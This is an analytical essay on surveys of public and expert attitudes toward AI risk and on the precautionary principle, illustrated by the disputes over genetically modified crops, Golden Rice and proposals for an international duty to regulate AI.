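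When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the answers do not show how large they think it is. A homeowner can be somewhat concerned about fire and think a fire very unlikely. By contrast, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study from June 2023 in which most of the 402 American participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Those participants were volunteers and answered different questions, so the two results cannot show how much opinion changed in between.

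### Slower, but not stopped

Americans who worry about AI mostly want it to develop more slowly. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

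In a September Quinnipiac poll, reported in the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 47 percent of respondents wanted to slow the development of powerful AI so that people could assess its safety, and 30 percent wanted to pause it for the same reason. Another 14 percent favoured the current pace and 5 percent a faster one. While 69 percent thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading the race. Trust was also low, with 74 percent having little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

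The results were similar in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults by YouGov, which draws its samples from volunteers. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most expected it to contribute to medical and scientific breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

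People are similarly both hopeful and fearful about AI's effect on work. In the CBS poll, more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. People in the poll who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about AI's other effects. Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

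People can favor precaution about AI and still support developing it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 Americans in May 2024. They asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, which is a strict version of the precautionary principle. Each additional point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with 0.22 points more concern about AI, but only 0.07 points less support for developing it. Between two people alike in the other traits measured, one who agreed strongly would be about 1.3 points more concerned than one who disagreed strongly, but only about 0.4 points less supportive. Opinions about Silicon Valley's innovators were more strongly related to support, which rose by 0.38 points with each point of agreement that they should have the freedom to innovate.

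### Differences between countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a 2025 Pew survey of adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from about half in the United States and Italy to 16 percent in South Korea.

A survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, published in 2021, suggested that people in poorer countries are more enthusiastic about AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that worry was the main response in the United States, Canada and Australia, while excitement was more common in India, Brazil and Nigeria. South Koreans stood out for calling AI useful.

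Wealth alone cannot explain these differences. South Korea is rich, yet its people were the least worried in Pew's survey, and by 2025 about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited. News coverage may matter. Brauner and colleagues cite a study in China in which people who followed the media more saw greater advantages in AI but no greater risks, and they suggest that government control of the media may be the reason. But countries also differ in their labour markets, in public trust in government, and in the connotations of the words used to translate "concerned" and "excited". Surveys of 8 or 25 countries cover too few to separate so many influences.

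### How experts and the public weigh risk and benefit

The psychologists who studied fear of nuclear power asked people to rate many hazards on the same scales. Philipp Brauner and four colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany applied this method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

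*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares the views of 119 academic AI experts with those of members of the German public, who number 1,110 in its abstract and 1,100 in its tables. A polling company selected the public sample to match the German population. The researchers found the experts, most of whom worked in Germany, through personal contacts, journals and conferences. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) dates the survey to early 2023, just after ChatGPT had made AI a constant news story.

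| Average over all statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more of these developments to happen, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. The average overall value was positive for 33 of the 71 statements among the experts and for 16 among the public. The absolute scores mean little, because the researchers chose how many unpleasant statements to include, but both groups rated the same list. Some of the individual ratings show where they disagreed:

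| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | −92.1 | −66.1 |
| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 2.9 | −33.5 |
| improves our health | 69.3 | 19.7 | 56.0 | 23.8 |
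| carries out medical diagnoses | 79.0 | 47.0 | 60.5 | 16.0 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4 | 29.7 | 38.5 | −15.1 |

The public liked the idea of AI making a diagnosis but not of AI deciding on the treatment, while the experts liked both. The German public rated AI improving health highest for overall value, which fits the hopes for medicine in the American polls.

These ratings are quick reactions, and some make no sense if taken literally. The public rated AI destroying humanity less negatively (−43) than AI supervising people's private lives (−51). Both the public and the experts also saw more personal risk in AI writing the news than in AI destroying humanity. People may have given a lower risk rating to an event they thought unlikely, although the survey asked about likelihood separately. The experts' ratings of single statements are also imprecise, because only about 25 of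 them rated each statement.

Both groups showed the inverse link between risk and benefit. Across the 71 statements, the correlation was −0.53 among the experts and −0.52 among the public, so the experts' knowledge did not remove the link. When the researchers compared each person's average ratings instead, the correlation was weaker for the experts (−0.30) than for the public (−0.64). Part of this correlation across people comes from chance, since someone who happened to draw many unpleasant statements would report high risks and low benefits.

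Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how far each person's average ratings of risk and benefit predicted that person's average rating of overall value:

- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

For the experts, a point of risk therefore counted about a third as much as a point of benefit (0.195 ÷ 0.623), and for the public about half as much (0.361 ÷ 0.703). The estimate for the experts is rough because there were only 119 of them. The weights also depend on the unit of comparison. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner and colleagues used only the public sample and compared statements instead of people. They found weights of 0.490 for risk and 0.672 for benefit, so risk counted almost three-quarters as much as benefit.

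The German public was less favourable to AI than the experts, mainly because it expected less benefit. Putting the public's average ratings, 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit, into the experts' formula gives a value of about −20, almost exactly what the public reported. The gap in overall value therefore comes from the different ratings of risk and benefit, and the formulas do not support the explanation that the public gives more weight to risk. In the experts' formula, the 20.5-point gap in benefit accounts for about 13 points of value and the 15.4-point gap in risk for only 3.

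### Why experts are more hopeful

American experts are also more hopeful than the public. In a comparison published in April 2025, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Forty-seven percent of the experts and 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned. Yet more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

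One explanation is that experts know more. Among the German public, people who felt better prepared to understand and use AI saw it as more beneficial and less risky, though the correlations were weak (0.27 and −0.18). But the public's guesses about how fast AI's abilities would grow look better so far than the experts'. In early 2023 the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would independently write scientific articles (44.0 against 18.5) and that it would become more intelligent than humans (17.6 against −5.9). By September 2026, AI systems were already solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

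The experts are also unrepresentative of the public, partly because people who dread a technology seldom make a career of it. In the German study, 78 percent of the experts were men and their median age was 36.5, while about half of the public sample were men and the median age was 51. Older Germans saw more risk and less benefit in AI. If age has the same effect among experts, a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that it accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in perceived risk and under a third of the gap in perceived benefit. Views also differ by sex, at least in the United States, where 63 percent of the men among Pew's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36 percent of the women did.

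Self-interest may explain some of the remaining gap between experts and the public. Compared with the public, the German experts thought AI was more likely to destroy many jobs, yet they rated this prospect as slightly positive, while the public rated it as clearly negative. Knowing more about AI cannot explain this difference, because the two groups largely agreed about what would happen but disagreed about whether it would be bad. The experts were also less worried about their own careers, which may have made it easier for them to welcome productivity gains that come from other people losing their jobs.

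Employers may also shape opinions. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25 percent of AI industry researchers thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academic researchers agreed with the public and were even more likely to want companies to ask creators for permission. But people who work for AI companies are not always optimistic about the technology. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

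### What AI researchers say about extinction

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts conducted the largest survey to ask AI researchers about extinction, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

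Wording made little difference when AI Impacts asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways. Its *FAQ* gives medians ranging from 5 to 10 percent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It links the concern about extinction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. That link is a reason to check who answered the survey and what they were asked, but it does not show that 5 percent is too high.

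AI researchers seldom name extinction when they are free to name any worry. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats did not dominate their answers. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about something nearly certain, such as AI-generated disinformation.

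People who seek out discussions of the danger give much higher figures. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their median estimate was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

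Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 48.5 percent expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 29 percent expected a bad one. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Thirty percent found it very plausible that an AI that improves itself could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 points. Cybernews also did not ask for a probability of extinction, so the poll cannot replace the 2023 figures.

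*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 survey for comparison, and put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' answers are not a second expert opinion, because the models were trained on human writing, including arguments about extinction and reports of earlier surveys.

### Optimism as a bias

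Some psychologists treat optimism about AI as an error that needs explaining. The best-known form, unrealistic optimism, is the belief that bad things are more likely to happen to other people than to oneself. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a representative survey by SWPS University in which Poles judged the risk from AI to be lowest for themselves and those close to them, higher for someone in their city, higher still for a Polish citizen, and highest for a person somewhere in the world. The pattern varied little with age, education or occupation.

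Some Poles do face less risk than others, so any one of these people could be right. But they cannot all be right, because in a representative sample the average risk to respondents should equal the risk to the average Pole. The comparison with the rest of the world is harder to judge, since people elsewhere may really face more danger. Some respondents may also have taken "a person in the world" to mean anyone at all, and AI is more likely to harm someone somewhere than to harm a particular Pole.

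Americans gave similar answers about work. In a Pew survey of 11,004 adults cited by Communications of the ACM, 62 percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. In this case, both expectations could be correct. Some respondents had retired or would soon retire, and a change that transforms a quarter of all jobs has a major impact on workers even if it does not affect most of them.

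Another form of bias is "pessimism aversion", a term that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, popularised for the habit of turning away from frightening conclusions. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) defines it as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers, and tests a questionnaire for it on 543 people from several countries. People who felt in control of their own lives tended to score higher and to like AI more. People who disliked taking risks did not score lower, which surprised the researchers.

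However, the scores overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether people felt positive or negative about AI. The questionnaire may therefore mostly measure how much people like AI. To show that respondents are too optimistic, researchers would need to know how dangerous AI is, which a questionnaire about attitudes cannot measure.

Trusting AI does not always make people less wary of it. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, distinguished several kinds of trust in a representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults. People who believed that AI was benevolent saw less risk in it, but those with a general readiness to trust AI saw both more benefit and more risk, a combination the paper calls "vigilant trust". Perceived benefit was the best predictor of whether people accepted AI, and perceived risk did not always make them less accepting.

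The affect heuristic predicts the opposite, that people who like a technology will see less risk in it. Perhaps people who take AI seriously expect it to have large effects, both good and bad. The German data offer slight support for this, since people who thought the 71 developments were more likely also tended to see more risk and more benefit in them. Another possible explanation is that some people agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would make trust, benefit and risk appear to rise together.

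### Why correlations do not reveal causes

Most of these studies surveyed each person once and looked for correlations between answers. Palm and colleagues found that Americans who had used an AI writing tool supported further AI development more than others did, by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale. Using AI may have increased their support. But people who already liked AI were also more likely to try it, and a job in technology could make someone both a user and a supporter. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

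Changes over time count against the simplest explanation, that using AI reliably makes people like it, because approval should then have grown as AI spread. Quinnipiac reported in March 2026 that Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. Experience may still have made some users more favourable while news about jobs or accidents worried everyone. Or new users may be people who need AI at work and never wanted it. Only surveying the same people repeatedly could show how their opinions changed after they began to use AI.

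The link between precaution and concern has a similar problem. Palm and colleagues treated belief in precaution as a possible source of concern about AI, but they measured that belief with a question about releasing AI applications. People who already feared AI had reason to favor precaution in their answers. A question about new medicines or chemicals would have been a better test of whether a cautious outlook comes before concern about AI.

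Experiments can establish a cause, though usually a narrow one. In *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese participants different scenarios about AI that generates text and images. Scenarios that made the AI seem useful or easy to use raised acceptance. Scenarios about lost social welfare, ethical conflict or lost personal property lowered it, and lost property had the largest effect.

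## Genetically modified crops: the precautionary principle in practice

Palm and colleagues asked Americans whether scientists should understand every possible problem before releasing more AI applications. Governments have argued over rules of this kind, which lawyers call the precautionary principle, since the 1980s. Weaker versions of the principle justify government regulation, and stronger versions require it. The best-known test of the principle is the long dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops.

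Genetically modified crops contain inserted genes that ordinary breeding could not easily supply. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. Most early varieties survived a weedkiller or made their own insecticide, using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Supporters expected bigger harvests and less spraying. Opponents feared new allergies, corporate control of seed, and the irreversible spread of genes into wild plants.

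### Three versions of the principle

In 1992, governments at a conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, which GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* reprints, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle does not commit them to any particular measure, and a government could still decline one because it cost too much.

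In 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network invited a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who wanted a stronger version of the precautionary principle to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement* called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", whether or not the harm would be serious. It also put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

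The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out a more bureaucratic version of the principle. Officials must first identify a possible danger and evaluate the science as fully as they can. If the remaining uncertainty is too great, they may then act, but they may also decide to do nothing or to fund more research. Any measure must be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks, and they must review it as the science develops.

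| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) | European Commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
| Response | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures | People should take precautions | Officials may act or decide not to |
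| Burden of proof | No rule | On whoever proposes the activity | On the producer where a product needs prior approval, otherwise case by case |
| Costs | Measures must be cost-effective | No cost test, but people must examine alternatives, including no action | Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting |

A scare over monarch butterflies shows how much the burden of proof matters. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that monarch caterpillars had died in the laboratory after eating leaves dusted with pollen from Bt maize. Under the Rio wording, a government could not cite the weakness of this evidence as a reason to delay a cheap precaution, such as a strip of ordinary maize around each field. The Commission's version would allow the same measure but require officials to review it. Under the Wingspread version, the seed company would have had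 to show that the pollen was harmless before anyone planted the maize. Field studies published in 2001 found that caterpillars were seldom exposed to enough pollen to harm them, but full-scale studies were possible only because farmers were already growing the crop.

### Europe stops approving crops

When the Commission published its guidance, the European Union (EU) had not approved a new GM crop since 1998. Companies already had to win approval for each crop before selling it, so the burden of proof was on them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any more approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Europeans had recent reason to distrust official assurances. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably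 spread to people. The halt in approvals lasted until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members can choose their own level of protection, but they need a risk assessment to support restrictions on food and plants. An exception allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, as long as the country seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission had cited this exception in 2000 as proof that WTO law accepts precaution.

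The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay", including in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It also ruled against six EU countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved. They could not rely on the exception for insufficient evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed those crops. Those assessments provided enough evidence to judge the crops, though they had not convinced the six governments. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law, but observed that no international court had yet recognised it as one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argues for applying the principle to AI, mentions that observation in a footnote.

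The ruling had little effect on cultivation. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without disputing the science, but they still import millions of tonnes of GM soya to feed livestock.

### What the crops did

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of some 900 studies of GM crops. Its committee found no substantiated evidence that the crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism or food allergies that GM food could explain. The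 comparison could have missed a small effect, but would probably have revealed a large one.

The environmental record was more mixed. The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental damage, and farmers who planted Bt varieties sprayed less insecticide. But weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkiller that farmers used with many GM crops, which the committee called a major agricultural problem. Supporters had also been wrong about yields, since national statistics showed no sign that genetic engineering had made American yields grow faster.

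Gains may have been larger in the Philippines, where farmers have grown Bt maize since 2002. Surveys in four provinces found that it raised productivity by an average of 30 percent, although the seed cost about twice as much. An economist presented these figures to Philippine judges at a workshop described in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology, ran the workshop with a pesticide and seed industry group. Farmers who can afford expensive seed may also get better harvests without it.

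Europe's halt now looks like a false alarm on food safety. It is fairer to judge the five governments by what they knew in 1999, when farmers had grown the crops on a large scale for only three years. Their position became harder to defend as the assessments accumulated, because even the Commission's version of the principle requires governments to reconsider when the evidence changes.

### Golden Rice and the price of delay

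Waiting for GM food would do little harm to Europeans, who had plenty to eat, but Golden Rice was meant for people who did not. Genetic engineers added two genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body converts into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, according to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

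Wesseler and Zilberman estimated how many healthy life years India lost because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. They started with an earlier study, which estimated that India was losing 2.3 million healthy life years a year to vitamin A deficiency. In that study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these, or 9 percent. The two economists assumed that farmers could have started growing it in 2002, and estimated the loss by 2012 at about 2 million life years, or 1.4 million when they discounted later years by 3 percent annually. Part of the discounted loss would come after 2012, because their formula delays the whole programme by ten years and farmers would have adopted the seed gradually.

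They also calculated how much harm Indian officials would have to fear from the rice to justify the delay. They valued a healthy life year at only $500, which made the rice worth $2.76 billion after subtracting the cost of introducing it. If officials feared some irreversible harm, gave an even chance that the fear was groundless, and expected to find out in about ten years, waiting would be worth $2.76 billion × 0.5 × 0.77, or $1.07 billion, where 0.77 allows for the benefits arriving late. Releasing the rice at once would be better unless the feared harm exceeded the difference of about $1.7 billion, which is 85 times the cost of introducing the rice.

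The economists inferred this fear from the delay, since nobody had measured it. They assumed that officials were weighing costs and benefits, but officials may have been thinking about elections or lawsuits. The model does explain why opponents gain most from the tactic of raising a new doubt shortly before a decision. If officials expect an answer within one year instead of ten, waiting costs less, and a feared harm of $1.4 billion is enough to justify it.

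Critics objected mainly to the starting date. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argued that the rice was late because breeders had not finished it. The prototype contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, while later lines, first reported in 2005, contained up to about 35. Breeders then still had to cross the trait into local varieties without losing yield. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002, and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Because regulators assess each separate insertion of the genes, called an event, testing several at once would have been very expensive, so the developers worked on them one after another.

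Other critics said that vitamin capsules, fortified food and better diets made the rice unnecessary. The economists agreed that there would be no need for it if affordable alternatives reached everyone, but pointed out that the deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Their argument is stronger here, since a cheap additional remedy is useful as long as the existing ones miss many children. Stone's objection is more serious, because the estimate shows roughly how much is lost by withholding a working crop for ten years, but not that opponents withheld one in 2002.

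### The Philippine courts

In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice. The Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit on 17 April 2024, after a petition by Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others. PhilRice, the state institute that had developed the rice with the International Rice Research Institute, had to stop propagating it (PhilRice, 2024). The court also blocked a Bt eggplant.

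The judges used the language of the Rio Declaration. Bautista reported in the Philippine Daily Inquirer that they ordered the halt because there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. According to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, they reasoned that grave threats could arise "because of the conflicting scientific views and uncertainties", and they barred commercial growing until government agencies submitted proof of safety. An opinion article, Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024), argued that the judges had misread the declaration.

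The objection is sound as far as the wording goes. Principle 15 applies when there is a threat of serious damage, and it bars governments from using uncertainty as an excuse to ignore that threat. The Philippine judges treated the uncertainty itself as the threat and demanded proof of safety, which is the Wingspread rule. Because scientists can nearly always find something to disagree about, opponents could use this reasoning to stop almost any new crop, including one meant to prevent blindness from vitamin A deficiency, which is also serious and irreversible.

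An earlier case over the eggplant had also shown that when a court forbids trials for lack of evidence, it makes that evidence harder to get. According to the Court of Appeals' decision (Ong, 2024), the same court stopped field trials of the eggplant in 2013, partly because existing rules could not guarantee its safety. The Supreme Court agreed in 2015 but reversed itself in 2016, mainly because the trials were already over. It added that a ruling against the eggplant would hinder further research, and quoted one of its justices, who wanted scientists to use the trial results to test claims about the crop.

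In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the order against Golden Rice and the eggplant, according to the US Department of Agriculture report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). In April 2026 regulators nonetheless approved a GM rice variety enriched with iron and zinc, and MASIPAG called for its immediate suspension, as Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reported.

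### Sunstein's objection and two replies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that a strong precautionary principle cannot guide anyone. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he pointed out that if a government must prevent whatever might cause serious harm, it may neither allow Golden Rice, which might have unforeseen effects, nor refuse it, because children might go blind without it. In a line that Druzin and colleagues quote, he described the principle as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they notice only some of the risks. The dangers of a new technology come to mind more easily than the familiar harms it might prevent, and many people assume that nature is kind.

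The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the cases in which people should prepare for the worst. He started from a decision rule called maximin, which compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

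- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the options they reject could end in an outcome they cannot accept
- the outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities

The case for precaution against Golden Rice fails the second condition, because a family whose child is going blind cares a great deal about what it could gain from the rice. European caution over weedkiller-tolerant maize comes closer to meeting that condition, because shoppers had little to gain from the maize. Opponents would still have needed to describe a realistic way the maize could lead to a disaster.

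Daniel Steel answered Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportionate, which has two parts. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to recommend it must not also forbid it. Among consistent precautions, people should prefer the less costly ones.

If the precautionary principle means "prevent anything that could conceivably cause serious harm", it supports both banning Golden Rice and not banning it, so it fails Steel's test. If the principle instead requires good scientific evidence of a route to serious harm, it counts against the ban, because vitamin A deficiency clearly meets that standard and the dangers of eating the rice do not. Steel's test removes Sunstein's paradox, but someone still has to decide how much evidence of a threat is enough, and much of the argument over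 GM crops was about that decision.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risk, thinks that irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, such as the world's ecosystems, needs a stricter rule than other harm. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and GM organisms, he and four co-authors, including Rupert Read, called such harm "ruin" and reserved the principle for it. They left most uses of nuclear power to ordinary risk analysis, because the damage from an accident is limited in extent.

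Taleb and his co-authors argued chiefly that small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If the chance of ruin is 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. After 500 years it is below 1 percent. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent leaves a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. A gambler who wins on average can recover from an ordinary loss by playing on, but not from ruin. Taleb's group therefore rejected the case for using GM crops against hunger, comparing it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money.

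The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade as people learn, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 percent. This gives Deutsch's faith in new knowledge some mathematical support, as long as people survive the early decades.

Critics mostly accept the argument about ruin but deny that it applies to crops. Taleb and his co-authors needed the probability that a GM plant would wreck the global ecosystem, and they had no measurement of it. Most crops compete badly with wild plants and depend on farmers, who can stop sowing a variety that causes trouble. Wesseler and Zilberman add that conventional breeding also changes plant genomes in unpredictable ways. Planting one variety everywhere is dangerous whether or not the variety is genetically engineered. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent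 of the American maize crop because most farmers were growing conventional hybrids with the same weakness.

Taleb and his co-authors replied that breeders change plants gradually and locally, while companies spread engineered varieties across continents within a few years. That is a good reason to introduce any new variety in stages, but it does not explain how maize could end civilisation. Without such an explanation, the precautionary argument applies equally to conventional seeds, or to refusing to develop crops that might prevent a famine.

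### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim that the precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties into public health and become a general principle of law. In their view, AI meets the principle's conditions because the possible harm is irreversible and experts disagree about how likely it is. They compare the situation to that of small island states in 1991, whose spokesman said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when refusing to wait for conclusive evidence of climate change.

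The rest of the argument relies on the right to life. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but they require states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. The threat need not be imminent. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered danger from sea level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the dangers of AI, license and supervise its developers, and cooperate.

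Several of these steps are open to challenge. As the three professors acknowledge, WTO judges have doubted whether the principle is established outside environmental law. The European human rights cases they cite concerned known kinds of danger, such as a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes, and a court might well treat a hypothetical superintelligence differently. China has never ratified the main UN treaty containing the right to life. The professors answer that the right binds every state as customary law, but there is no obvious court in which to enforce it against China.

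The versions of the principle differ in how much they would require. Under the Rio wording, governments could not use disagreement among AI researchers as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, such as mandatory safety tests. Under the Commission's version, governments could impose the tests after a scientific evaluation, provided they kept the tests proportionate and reviewed them.

A principle that permits action without requiring it can still help a government in a trade dispute. The WTO's appeal judges held in a case about asbestos that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted a foreign AI model could try the same defence.

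Druzin and colleagues go much further. They propose shifting the burden of proof to developers, who they argue know most about their products. No state, in their view, should allow an AI product on the market until people fully understand its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. The rule would also be a ban in practice, because no accepted test can show that a frontier model poses no existential risk, whereas a drug company can run a trial with agreed criteria for success. And because the rule applies when a product goes on sale, it would come too late if developers lost control of a system while training it or using it internally.

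Advocates of innovation reject even the milder versions of the precautionary principle for now. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2022 that regulation of existential risk from AI should wait until regulators know more, because AI's benefits are certain and substantial and there is no consensus that it poses such a risk. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in 2019 that precaution would undermine economic growth and social progress. They thought exaggerated fears would lead governments to create barriers where existing or more carefully designed rules would be enough.

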